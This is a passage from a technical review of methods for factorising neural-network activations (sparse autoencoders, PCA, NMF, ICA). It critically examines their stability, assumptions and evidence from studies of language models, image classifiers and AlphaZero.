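| Components | Match under another seed (Gemini) | Match in every larger SAE (Gemini) | Match in every larger SAE (Nemotron) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 (91.8%) | 303 (59.2%) | 259 (50.6%) |
| 4,096 | 3,564 (87.0%) | 2,974 (72.6%) | 2,841 (69.4%) |
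| 32,768 | 17,856 (54.5%) | 15,881 (48.5%) | 12,750 (38.9%) |

As the SAE grows, the share of components that survive a change of seed falls, as Paulo and Belrose found, but the number that survive rises from 470 to 17,856. Paulo and Belrose conclude from the falling share that SAEs diverge with scale, while Peng and colleagues conclude from the persistent components that scaling up recovers more atoms. Both can be right if a larger SAE adds some often-active components that every run finds and a larger number of rarely active ones that differ between runs. Paulo and Belrose's data partly support this. The most often active components tended to appear in all nine of their SAEs and the least active in only one, although many unshared components were active quite often.

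The remaining difference, 54.5 against 42 per cent at the same size, may be because Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder directions to match, or because they studied the inside of a language model rather than the output of an embedding model. Peng and colleagues did not report a second seed for their two largest sizes, so the case for scaling is untested at those sizes, where it matters most. The components also vary with the limit $s$, as well as with the seed. When Peng and colleagues changed only $s$, from 64 to 128, in SAEs with 32,768 components, 50.3 per cent of the Gemini components and 55.5 per cent of the Nemotron components had a match in the original.

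### Why a stable component can still be wrong

A method can return the same components on every run and still be wrong. A program that returned the same components for every table would score perfectly on stability, and PCA repeats its components exactly even when the underlying patterns are not at right angles. Errors caused by the objective also repeat across runs. In the example with two neurons and a limit of one, the tilted pair has a lower error than any other pair, so every run that optimises well will return the same wrong component.

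The figures for the smallest SAE suggest that this happens in practice. Of its 512 components, 470 reappeared under another seed, but only 303 had a match in every larger SAE. At least 167 components were reproducible at that size but had no match in at least one larger SAE. On the atomic theory, these are molecules, stable mixtures that split into their parts when an SAE has enough components to represent them separately. An analyst could not have identified them from the two runs at size 512 alone.

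Persistence across sizes is a harder test, but components can pass it without reflecting anything the network learned. If the texts are short, the untrained model that adds up random word vectors also satisfies the postulate of the atomic theory, with words as atoms and word counts as coefficients. SAEs of different sizes trained on its output could agree on the common words, and so could two SAEs trained on different collections of text, because the same words are common in both. Attributing such agreement to training would require running the same comparisons on an untrained copy of the embedding model and finding less agreement there.

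## Measurements: whether real activations fit the assumptions

In the tests on synthetic data, the experimenters made every input a sparse sum of fixed patterns, so the methods' assumptions held by construction. A trained network's activations may not fit these assumptions, but researchers can measure how closely they fit each one.

### Whether patterns add

If two patterns add, the change that one makes to the activations does not depend on whether the other is present. This can be checked with four inputs, one containing both A and B, one only A, one only B and one neither. Under the mixing model,

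$$x_{AB}-x_A-x_B+x_0=0,$$

because each pattern appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Anything left over is an interaction between A and B.

Word analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman" are a version of this test. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) applies it to models trained on short sequences of digits. The vector for 2 1 7, minus the vector for 3 1 0, plus the vector for 3 5 0, should give the vector for 2 5 7. The candidate closest to the result was correct 99.2 per cent of the time. The test is lenient because an interaction can be fairly large without making a wrong sequence the closest match.

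*Everyone Was Right* (2026) divides the variation in a token's activations in language models into parts due to the word, the class the word belongs to in that context, and the interaction between the two, plus a remainder specific to the context. The word accounts for 19 to 38 per cent of the variation, the class for 1 to 3 per cent and the interaction for 2 to 8 per cent. The interaction is almost absent at the first layer and grows as the model incorporates more context. The effects of word and class are therefore close to additive, but the test does not cover the remainder, which makes up 56 to 72 per cent of the variation.

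Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, disputes the additive model. He proposes that the same neurons encode which concepts are present and how they combine, so that "surprise" means something different with "birthday" than with "diagnosis". He trained a top-k SAE with 50,000 components on one layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second model to predict the SAE's errors from its coefficients. The second model, which used linear terms and products of coefficients, reduced the error by 23.4 per cent. The linear terms made up 95.5 per cent of the correction and the products 4.5 per cent.

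A linear correction is not evidence against additivity. If $W$ contains the correction for each component, the new reconstruction is $CD+CW=C(D+W)$, which is still the mixing model, with different components. When Claflin trained all the parts together, the error was 41.3 per cent lower than the SAE's, but the products again added little. The linear terms alone reduced the distortion of the model's predictions by 50.9 per cent, and the linear terms and products together reduced it by 51.9 per cent.

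He also changed one component derived from the second model and found that the effect on the model's word choices depended jointly on formality and emotion (p = 0.027). Changing the linear terms had no such effect. This is some evidence that products matter, but it comes from one component in one layer. The layers after it are nonlinear, so even a purely additive change could have a non-additive effect on the output.

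Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, add products to the SAE's decoder:

$$\hat x=\sum_h c_h d_h+\lambda\sum_{g,h}c_g c_h\,b_{gh}+\cdots,$$

where $b_{gh}$ is a pattern that appears only when components $g$ and $h$ are both active, and the dots stand for similar terms with three components. Their example is "Starbucks", which is more than a star and some coffee. Across four language models, classifiers that used the coefficients to detect concepts scored about 8 per cent better than with ordinary SAEs, while the reconstruction error was about the same. The products thus made the coefficients more useful without explaining much that an additive dictionary had missed.

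An additive dictionary can fit an interaction by giving it its own component, so a low error doesn't rule out interactions. Suppose "star" has the activations (1, 0, 0), "coffee" has (0, 1, 0), and the two together have (1, 1, 1) instead of (1, 1, 0). An SAE with a third component, (0, 0, 1), for Starbucks fits all three inputs exactly. The four-input test still detects the interaction, because (1, 1, 1) − (1, 0, 0) − (0, 1, 0) + (0, 0, 0) = (0, 0, 1).

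An analyst can run the same test on the layer to be factorised by writing many sets of four sentences that vary two concepts, A and B, and averaging the results. The interaction vector should be short compared with the effects of A and B alone. Its length will never be exactly zero in a finite sample, so the analyst also needs to estimate how long it would be by chance, for example by shuffling the labels.

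A linear probe (a weighted sum of activations that predicts a concept) can't replace this test, because it can succeed even when the activations are not a sum of fixed directions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation, in which the activations are a sum of directions, from linear accessibility, in which a weighted sum can read a concept out. For example, if one neuron outputs $a$ and another outputs $a^2$, a probe can read $a$ perfectly from the first neuron, but the pair of outputs is not a multiple of one fixed direction as $a$ varies.

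### Concepts that need several dimensions

Activations can be sums of patterns even if some concepts need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that the days of the week lie in order around a circle in the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and the months of the year lie around another. A circle takes up two dimensions, and neither coordinate alone identifies the day.

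Two dimensions can also be just two ordinary components side by side, so Engels and colleagues count a feature as irreducible only if no rotation or shift splits it in either of two ways. In the first, the parts are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be. In the second, the parts never occur together, as with separate directions for different breeds of dog. Real data rarely meet such definitions exactly, so they use two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two axes over all rotations, and it is low when the parts are close to independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a thin band:

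$$M_\varepsilon=\max_{v,\,b}\ \Pr\Bigl(|v\cdot f+b|<\varepsilon\sqrt{\mathbb E\,(v\cdot f+b)^2}\Bigr),$$

where $f$ is the feature's vector, $v$ a direction and $b$ an offset. If each day had its own direction, projecting onto Monday's would give zero for the other six days, and the index would be 6/7, or 86 per cent. For seven days evenly spaced on a circle, a band with $\varepsilon=0.1$ can contain only two of them, or 29 per cent.

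SAEs can help to find such features because they tend to represent a circle with many components that point to different places on it. Two components could span the plane, but both would be active for most days, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped SAE components with similar directions, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and scored the resulting shapes. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, the group for days ranked 9th, years 15th and months 28th.

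Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. In early layers, moving the activations to another day's place on the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the whole layer's activations. GPT-2 also has the circles but correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions about days and 10 of 144 about months, so a clear geometric shape does not guarantee that a model can compute with it.

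A factorisation can still reconstruct a circle exactly, but its individual components can be hard to interpret. PCA may find the right plane, but if the points are evenly spaced, all directions in the plane have equal variance, so the choice of axes is arbitrary. An SAE may have a component for each day without showing that the days form a cycle. Before interpreting components one by one, an analyst can group those with similar directions, plot each group's reconstruction and compute the two scores. In GPT-2, the circle usually appeared in the second and third principal components of the group, because the first measured how strongly the whole concept was present.

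It is unclear how common such features are. Engels and colleagues found few that they could interpret, and they do not know whether others are rare, have more than two dimensions, or were missed by their grouping method.

### Whether activations are non-negative

NMF requires non-negative data, and whether a layer's activations are non-negative depends on its activation function. ReLU outputs $\max(0,z)$, which is never negative. GELU, which GPT-2 uses, outputs $z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $z$. This output is slightly negative when $z$ is negative, with a minimum of about −0.17.

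Each neuron in a gated layer, the standard design in the Llama and Gemma models, multiplies two numbers computed from the same input. Only one passes through a function like GELU, and the other can have any sign. If the function outputs 2.9 and the other number is −2, the neuron outputs −5.8. Negative activations in a gated layer can therefore be as large as positive ones. Negative values can also be as large as positive ones in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output, even in a model with ReLU neurons.

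Adding a constant to every entry creates structure that was not in the data. Suppose the only component is (1, −1), and three inputs contain it in the amounts 0, 1 and 2. Their activations are (0, 0), (1, −1) and (2, −2). After adding 2 to every entry, they are

$$(2,2),\quad(3,1),\quad(4,0).$$

These rows are no longer multiples of one pattern, so NMF needs two components. One must point along (1, 0), but the other can be (1, 1), (0, 1) or anything in between. If the analyst instead adds 2 to the second neuron only, the rows become (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0), and the components must be (1, 0) and (0, 1). The (0, 1) component is then strongest in the input that contained nothing. The number of components, their directions and whether they are unique all depend on an added constant that has nothing to do with the network.

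Shifting also makes the fit look better than it is. The squared entries sum to 10 in the original table and 34 in the first shifted table. A component with equal weights on both neurons accounts for 24 of the 34, or 71 per cent, but explains none of the original variation.

Without a shift, NMF cannot reconstruct negative entries, so its squared error is at least the sum of their squares. Dividing that sum by the sum of all squared entries gives the minimum relative squared error, whatever the number of components. In the example, this minimum is 50 per cent. In a GELU layer, it is often small enough that the negative entries can be set to zero, but in a gated layer or the residual stream, semi-NMF is usually the safer choice.

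### A few very large activations

All methods that minimise squared error assume that large variation matters more than small variation. In many language models, a few neurons take very large values on a few tokens, often including the first. These massive activations can be nearly the same for any text. They help create attention sinks, tokens that the model attends to largely regardless of their content.

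Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show how this distorts the results. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variance lay along the first principal component (PC1). If PC1's share is $w$, the unexplained share of the total variance is

$$\text{total error}=w\times\text{error along PC1}+(1-w)\times\text{error elsewhere}.$$

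For Qwen-2.5-7B, $w$ is 99.89 per cent and an SAE reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly. On held-out text, the SAE left 33 per cent of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, but this added only 0.04 percentage points to the total error. An analyst would therefore report that the SAE explains 99.96 per cent of the variance.

PC1 also makes it harder to tell which components are important. A top-k SAE can represent PC1 with one component pointing along it, or with several whose sideways parts cancel. If PC1 points along (1, 0), for example, the components (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87) add up to it. There are infinitely many such combinations, so each training run can produce a different one. Removing one of the pair leaves a large sideways error, which makes that component look crucial to the model. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 components whose removal did the most damage had no match in an SAE trained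 with another seed, compared with about 27 expected for 50 components chosen at random.

The proposed remedy, called a bypass, has four steps:

1. Subtract the mean activation and compute PC1.
2. Subtract each activation's projection onto PC1.
3. Train the SAE on what remains.
4. Add the projection and the mean back to the SAE's output before passing it to the language model.

The model keeps the signal it uses for attention sinks, but the SAE no longer uses components to represent it. In the models whose most important components had been unstable, the share of the top 50 with a match in another run rose from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent.

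The table gives the percentage of variance outside PC1 that each method left unexplained on a sample of the training activations. Every method used 64 coefficients per token, not counting the one for PC1 in the bypass. In the second PCA column, the 64 components can differ from token to token.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | PCA | PCA, best 64 per token | Standard SAE | Bypass SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
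| GPT-2 | 97 | 54.5 | 36.2 | 14.1 | 13.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 | 59.5 | 47.2 | 31.6 | 21.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78 | 52.3 | 42.6 | 20.7 | 20.4 |

The bypass greatly improved reconstruction only in Qwen. On the few tokens with massive activations, the standard SAEs for Qwen and GPT-2 each used about 63 of their 64 active components on patterns partly aligned with PC1. On ordinary tokens, Qwen's SAE still used 27 components this way, while GPT-2's used only 3, so the bypass freed far more capacity in Qwen.

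Between 44 and 68 per cent of all components have a match in another run, with or without the bypass, so most of the disagreement between seeds has another cause. With the bypass, automatic descriptions of the most important components became more accurate in GPT-2, Qwen and the Pythia models, but less accurate in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. An L1 penalty on the coefficients also stabilises the top components, because two sideways components need larger coefficients than one aligned with PC1. In GPT-2, a small penalty raised the share of the top 50 components with a match from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent, with almost no change in error.

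Analysts can check for this by computing PC1's share of the variance and reporting the error outside PC1 alongside the total. The share varies by layer (in Pythia-1.4B it was 94 per cent in the middle and 11 per cent at the end) and by which tokens are included. Leaving out the first token lowered it from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen it stayed at 99.7 per cent. Normalising each token's activations can also help. Delisle and Tan found that for OpenAI's published GPT-2 SAEs, the total error and the error outside PC1 were nearly equal on the normalised activations the SAEs were trained on, but differed by a factor of 11 on the original scale.

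### Sparsity and the shape of concepts

If every input contained at most 64 patterns from a dictionary of the right size, a top-k SAE's error should fall steeply until the limit $s$ reached 64 and then level off. In Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 experiments, the unexplained variance outside PC1 was 18.3 per cent with $s=32$, 14.9 per cent with 64 and 11.3 per cent with 128, so it had not levelled off. These SAEs had only 3,072 components, and doubling that number also reduced the error, so missing components could explain why no natural limit appeared. An analyst can test this by plotting error against $s$ for several dictionary sizes and checking whether it levels off at the same $s$. SAEs reconstruct much better than PCA with the same number of coefficients, which supports the weaker claim that a few well-chosen patterns describe most of an activation.

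A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also assumes something about where a concept's inputs lie in the space. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives this assumption from the set of inputs that activate a component. For ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, that set is everything on one side of a flat boundary. If three concepts lie in the same direction from the origin at distances 1, 2 and 3, a component can be active for the third alone or for the second and third together, but never for the second alone.

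In a top-k SAE, the components compete to be active, so the boundaries are more flexible and depend mainly on angle. However, every input gets k active components, which suits concepts that all need the same number of dimensions.

| SAE | Concepts it can separate | Number of active components |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | Those that a flat boundary separates from the rest | Can vary by input |
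| Top-k | Those that differ in angle | The same for every input |

Hindupur and colleagues tested both limits on artificial clusters of points. When a flat boundary could not separate a cluster from the others, no component of a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE detected it with an F1 score above 0.5 (F1 accounts for missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). For a separable cluster, the score was 1. A second data set had five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. A top-k SAE explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when k, the number of components it can use for each input, exceeded the cluster's dimension, so no low value of k suited all five.

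They also designed an SAE without these two limits, called SpaDE. It compares an input $x$ with a set of reference points $w_h$ and computes the coefficients as

$$c=\operatorname{sparsemax}\bigl(-\lambda\,\|x-w_1\|^2,\ \dots,\ -\lambda\,\|x-w_k\|^2\bigr).$$

Sparsemax finds the list of non-negative numbers adding up to one that is closest to its input, and usually sets many of them to zero. SpaDE, which uses sparsemax, detected both kinds of cluster perfectly. On activations of the vision network DINOv2 for ten classes of image, SpaDE's best components had higher F1 scores than those of the other SAEs, and for a few classes, such as French horns, the score was 1.

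These tests favour SpaDE because each input belongs to only one concept, and distances to reference points are well suited to detecting clusters. In the mixing model, an input can contain several concepts at once. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes a choice between treating concepts as directions and treating them as points. If concepts are directions, doubling an activation vector doubles the amount of each concept in it. If they are points, reconstructions are weighted averages of the dictionary's points, so the doubled vector may represent something else or be impossible to reconstruct. To represent the circle of weekdays, a dictionary of directions needs enough components to span the circle's plane, while a dictionary of points needs points spread around the circle.

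To choose between these SAEs, an analyst needs labelled inputs for a few concepts. The analyst can roughly estimate each concept's dimension by running PCA on its inputs alone and counting the components needed to explain 99 per cent of the variance. If the dimensions differ widely, a fixed limit $s$ is a poor choice. To test a concept's shape, the analyst can compare how accurately a linear classifier and a more flexible one detect it. A single component of a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE is a linear detector, so it cannot be more accurate than the best linear classifier, however large the SAE is.

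## Descriptive studies: what components of activations look like

Researchers have named components in networks trained on photographs, chess and text by examining the inputs on which each component has the largest coefficients. The results are most convincing when the researchers chose components at random and tested each description on new inputs.

### Turning images into rows

Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, whose layers keep the layout of the image. Each layer outputs an array with a height, a width and a number of channels. Each channel applies one small filter at every position, so it measures the same thing throughout the image. The activations of all the channels at one position form a vector that describes one patch of the image.

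*Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk, 2018) arranges activations in a table where each row is a position in an image and each column is a channel. With $n$ images, arrays of size $h \times w \times c$ become a table with $nhw$ rows and $c$ columns. In the deepest convolutional layer of VGG-19, an image classifier, a picture 224 pixels wide gives a 14 × 14 × 512 array, so five pictures give 980 rows and 512 columns. This layout allows one component to represent a dog's head wherever it appears. If each row held an image's whole array, a head on the left would fill different columns from a head on the right, and the factorisation would need a separate component for each place.

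VGG-19 uses ReLU, so NMF needs no shift. After fitting, each column of $C$ holds one component's coefficients for every position in every picture. Arranging them back into grids gives a heat map for each picture, which shows where the component is strong. The factorisation itself ignores the layout, since shuffling the rows of $X$ would only shuffle the rows of $C$. A heat map that picks out one connected region therefore reflects the activations, not a preference built into NMF. (Neighbouring patches overlap, though, which makes their activations similar in any convolutional network.)

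### Parts of objects

On photographs of a gymnast, a single component covered most of her body. With two components, one covered her midsection and the other her limbs. With three, her arms and legs were separated, and with four, one component covered the beam. Elephants divided in a similar way into legs, torso, back and head. NMF is run from scratch for each number of components, so later components don't have to subdivide earlier ones. Collins and colleagues conclude that parts form a hierarchy in the network's activations. The method also worked on sets of as few as five pictures, and on pyramids and the Taj Mahal, which VGG-19 had not been trained to recognise.

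They checked the heat maps against hand-drawn outlines of the parts. They kept roughly the strongest quarter of each component's heat map values as a mask, and named the component after every part that the mask more than half covered. They then scored the match by dividing the area shared by the mask and the named parts by the total area the two cover together. With four components on the pyramid pictures, the score was 52 per cent for pyramids, 37 for animals and 12 for people.

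This procedure is too harsh when the mask is much larger than the part. If a part takes up 5 per cent of the pixels and the mask takes up 25 per cent, the score cannot exceed 20 per cent, even if the mask contains the whole part. The procedure is also too lenient on components that mix parts, because it gives them a combined name instead of a low score. One elephant component, for example, scored 58 per cent as "torso/back/head".

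In a stricter test on cows and horses, Collins and colleagues named three components for each animal after looking at only five of about 140 pictures, then scored the names on the whole set. Cow heads scored 41 per cent and cow legs 22, against 42 and 31 for a method trained on labelled parts. Horse heads scored 29 per cent against 47. The names therefore generalised well from the five pictures for cow heads, but less well for horse heads. Some apparent errors were due to the labels. For example, two motorbike components both matched "wheel", but the heat maps showed that one covered the top of the wheel and the other the bottom.

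Whole images can still serve as rows if the aim is to group images rather than to locate parts. Saini and Papalexakis (2020), in *Analyzing Representations inside Convolutional Neural Networks*, factorised the pixels and the activations of several layers together, with one shared table of coefficients. Leaving out penalty terms, they minimised

$$\|X_{\text{pixels}}-CD_{\text{pixels}}\|^2+\sum_{\ell}\|X_\ell-CD_\ell\|^2,$$

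with every entry non-negative, where $\ell$ runs over the layers. Each component then has an average picture as well as a group of neurons in every layer. In a network trained on 100 classes of small photographs, components for different kinds of object shared fewer neurons in deeper layers. Saini and Papalexakis named each component after the group of classes with the largest coefficients and checked the name against the top images. That check is weak, because a component for blue backgrounds could also have sea animals at the top of its list.

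### Components behind a prediction

A heat map shows where a component is present, but not whether it affects the network's answer. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) addressed both in an interactive display. It used NMF to reduce the hundreds of channels in a layer to a few groups of neurons. For each group, it showed a heat map, a synthetic image that strongly activates the group, and an estimate of how much the group supports each possible answer. It fitted the groups to each picture separately, so a group in one picture may have no counterpart in another.

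Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, instead looked for components shared by many pictures of a class. Their method cuts the pictures into crops, passes each crop through the network, averages the activations over all positions and uses the result as one row of the table. It then applies NMF to the table. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis with a chapter on the method, warns that using only correctly classified pictures could hide biases and failures.

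CRAFT has a recursive step for components whose crops seem to have little in common. It takes the crops with the largest coefficients, computes their activations in an earlier layer and factorises those. It uses an earlier layer because a late layer may have merged several concepts that are evidence for the same class, while the earlier layer still represents them separately.

To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies each component's coefficients by a random amount between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and records the network's score for the class. If $M_h$ is the multiplier for component $h$ and $Y$ is the class score, the component's importance is

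$$S_h=\frac{\mathbb E\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid M_g\text{ for all }g\neq h)\bigr]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)} .$$

A component's importance is its total Sobol index, the share of the variance in the score that remains, on average, when every other component's multiplier is fixed. It includes effects that depend on combinations of components. Suppose the score is 1 when two components are both present and 0 otherwise, and a coin flip switches each component on or off. The variance of the score is 3/16. With the other component fixed, the remaining variance is 1/4 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 1/8. Each component therefore has an importance of 2/3, and the two add up to more than 1 because their joint effect is counted in both.

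In one example, a network classified a picture of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. An ordinary heat map shows only which pixels mattered. CRAFT found two influential components, which its developers named "dirt" and "ski pants". The developers suggest that the network had learned to associate shovels with the clothes of people clearing snow. The importance scores are evidence that these components affected the answer, but the name "ski pants" and the link to snow are human interpretations. Editing the trousers out of the picture would test these interpretations more directly.

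The CRAFT paper also reports an experiment in which participants studied explanations of a network's answers and then tried to predict its answers on new pictures. They predicted significantly better with CRAFT than with earlier methods in two of three scenarios. In another experiment, participants usually judged that the crops of a component from the recursive step belonged together better than those of the component it came from. Success at prediction shows that the explanations are useful as a whole, but people could succeed without having the right name for any one component.

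Researchers have also applied this approach to models that handle both pictures and text. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) factorises the representations of pictures for which a model predicts a particular word. Because these representations contain negative numbers, it uses semi-NMF, with an L1 penalty to keep the number of components per picture small.

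### Fixing the names first

In the methods above, people name the components after the fit. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, reverse this order with a method called Language-Anchored Decomposition:

1. A language model lists 25 visual concepts for a class, such as "pointy ears" and "whiskers" for cats.
2. For each position in a picture, the method draws a red circle there and uses CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text, to measure how well the circled picture matches each concept.
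3. These measurements become the coefficients $C$, and the method finds the non-negative components $D$ that best rebuild the classifier's activations from them.
4. For a new picture, it keeps $D$ fixed and estimates the coefficients from the activations by non-negative least squares.

With $C$ fixed, fitting took 0.03 seconds per class, compared with 0.5 for CRAFT, but generating the list of concepts took about another 15 seconds. The table compares the results for 500 classes of photograph. ICE and FACE are two other methods based on NMF, and FACE also fits the classifier's output. The insertion score measures how well the most important components restore the network's prediction, and the deletion score measures how much removing them damages it. Higher is better for both.

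| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Language-Anchored Decomposition | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| The same, with learned coefficients | 0.942 | 0.507 |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 |

Akash and colleagues conclude from the fall to 0.507 that language steers the method towards components that matter to the classifier. But CRAFT also learns its coefficients and scored 0.808, so learned coefficients alone do not explain such a low score. The comparison also does not separate the effect of using meaningful words from the effect of fixing the coefficients, which could be tested by repeating the fit for cats with the words for guitars.

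The names may also be wrong, because the method uses CLIP's measurements to tie each component to a phrase during fitting but not to explain a new picture. Suppose CLIP's map for "whiskers" covers a cat's whole face and the classifier has a strong pattern for eyes. The fit may then give the "whiskers" component the eye pattern, and on new pictures it would highlight eyes under the wrong name. Akash and colleagues report that the coefficients change considerably when the method estimates them from activations. They see this as evidence that the classifier determines which concepts remain, but it also means that the words no longer constrain the coefficients. Hand-drawn outlines like those Collins and colleagues used could show whether the names still fit.

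In *Tackling Interpretability in Audio Classification Networks with Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, Parekh, Parekh and colleagues (2023) studied sound and fixed the components instead of the coefficients. They learned the components from spectrograms, which record the strength of each frequency over time, and trained a small network to predict the coefficients from a classifier's hidden layers. Because each component is a pattern in the sound rather than in the activations, a person can listen to it, but the method does not reveal how the classifier's neurons encode it.

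### Chess positions

AlphaZero is a chess program that learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, so any human concepts in its activations cannot have come from human examples or labels. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues first tested for a list of known concepts, such as threats to a queen. They then used NMF to look for patterns that were not on the list.

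Each block of AlphaZero's network outputs an 8 × 8 × 256 array, with 256 values for each square of the board. With one row per square, 10,000 randomly selected inputs gave a matrix of 640,000 rows and 256 columns for each block. In each of 20 blocks, 36 components were fitted, 720 in total, and each component's coefficients were displayed as shading on the board.

Some components had clear chess meanings. One in the first block marked squares up to three away that the player's pieces could reach by moving diagonally towards the upper right. The three-square limit fits the network's design, since each convolution combines information only from adjacent squares, so a long move takes several blocks to compute. A component in the third block appeared to count how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square, which would help in judging exchanges. Another seemed to mark good moves for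 the current player, with strong shading on an undefended enemy queen.

Most components in later blocks remained unexplained. McGrath and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. The number of components may be wrong, a component may represent something too complex to understand without tracing it back through earlier blocks, or the activations at a square may no longer describe that square. The network's design encourages activations to correspond to their squares but does not guarantee it, and the shading would be misleading if they did not.

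The paper shows only highlights, but all 720 components are available online with 50 randomly selected positions. McGrath and colleagues say that their interpretations hold in most of these positions, and that only quantitative tests could make them definitive. Chess is well suited to such tests because a program could count the attackers of every square in all 10,000 positions and compare the counts with the coefficients of the component from the third block.

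### Components in language models

For text, each row is normally one token in its context. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) applied sparse dictionary learning with non-negative coefficients to BERT, an early transformer. It fitted a single dictionary to activations pooled from all the layers, so the amount of each component could be followed from layer to layer without matching components between separate fits.

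Yun and co-authors described three kinds of component. Components strong in early layers separated the meanings of a word, for example by picking out "left" in the sense of departing. Those that became strong in middle layers responded to sentence patterns, and those that appeared in later layers depended on connections across longer stretches of text.

Liu and Han's ICA Lens measured this dependence on context for components of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. For each component, they took about 20 tokens with large coefficients. They then shortened the preceding text to find the fewest tokens, up to 11, that kept the component among the 15 strongest with the same sign. Most components in early layers needed only the token itself or a few words before it. Components that needed more context gradually became more common with depth, but those that needed the most were often most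 common in middle layers.

They also measured each component's excess kurtosis, which is high when its coefficients are usually near their average and occasionally far from it:

$$\kappa=\frac1n\sum_i\Bigl(\frac{c_i-\bar c}{\sigma}\Bigr)^4-3 .$$

Here $\bar c$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the coefficients. A Gaussian distribution has $\kappa=0$, while a coefficient that is 1 on one token in a hundred and 0 on the rest has $\kappa\approx95$. ICA components had higher kurtosis than SAE components, and much higher kurtosis than random directions. ICA looks for non-Gaussian coefficients, so this shows that the algorithm worked, but not that its components are meaningful.

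Components with high kurtosis tended to need less context (correlations of −0.41 to −0.50). Liu and Han suggest this is one reason such components are easier to describe, because the word or phrase that triggers them is visible in every example. Methods that find many simple word detectors may therefore get higher naming scores.

### A random audit

To find out how many of their components people could describe, Liu and Han randomly selected 50 converged components from each of the three models. These included some from the embedding layer, where each token has the same vector in every context. Positive and negative coefficients of the same ICA component may have different meanings, so Liu and Han labelled only the sign with the strongest example.

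The annotators looked at examples with large coefficients and proposed a label. They wrote sentences that should activate the component and similar ones that should not, and revised the label if these predictions failed. One component labelled "after" had a coefficient of −22.7 in "The puppy ran after the ball", but only 1.5 when "through" replaced "after". Another component had a coefficient of 21.5 on advice about a video-game battle and 0.2 on a sentence with the same structure about a dinner.

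Of the 150 components, 142 received a label, 127 of them with high confidence. The largest group, 54 components, responded mainly to particular words, while 33 responded to short phrases and 20 to sentence-level patterns or topics. A second expert tested the 127 confident labels on new sentences and found 121 supported and the other six partly supported.

Random selection and tests on new sentences make this much stronger evidence than a set of hand-picked examples. But the second expert saw the original labels before writing the tests, so the two judgements were not independent. A blind test would give someone only the label and ask them to predict the coefficients on new text. The audit also lacks a control, such as random directions or an untrained model, so it is unclear how much of the success rate is due to ICA and how much to what the models learned.

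The second expert also made many labels more specific. The original label for one component, "scientific research, citation", described the texts correctly, but the component responded specifically to the full stop at the end of a reference's title.

### Partial overlap with SAE components

For each ICA component, Liu and Han found the SAE component in the same layer with the closest direction. Most pairs had moderate cosine similarities, but some were very low and some were high. In GPT-2, the examples they give range from 0.10 to 0.75. A random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.15 with the nearest of 30,000 other random directions, so a similarity of 0.10 is no better than chance, while the "after" component's 0.44 is well above it.

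They also checked whether the nearest SAE component was active on the token where the ICA component was strongest. It was inactive in the lowest-similarity example from each model but active in the middle and highest ones. For "after", it was the most active SAE component on that token. The two methods therefore find some of the same components despite having different objectives, which makes those components less likely to be products of either objective alone. Components without a match may still be meaningful, because ICA can return at most 768 components here, while the SAE has tens of thousands.

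The two methods also divide up a sentence differently. In a sentence about a visit to a bank, one ICA component stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash", while most SAE components peaked on one token or a short span. This difference would be expected because an SAE limits the number of active components and ICA does not. It is not evidence of whether the model itself represents the topic as one lasting signal or a series of brief ones.

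### Where inspection goes wrong

Choosing which examples to show can make a method look better than it is. For each class in one of their figures, Collins and colleagues showed four pictures that their method had divided successfully and one failure. A reader cannot estimate a success rate from such a figure. Akash and colleagues avoided part of this problem by deciding in advance to show the picture with the median insertion score in each class. For components, the equivalent is to show a random sample without removing those nobody could name.

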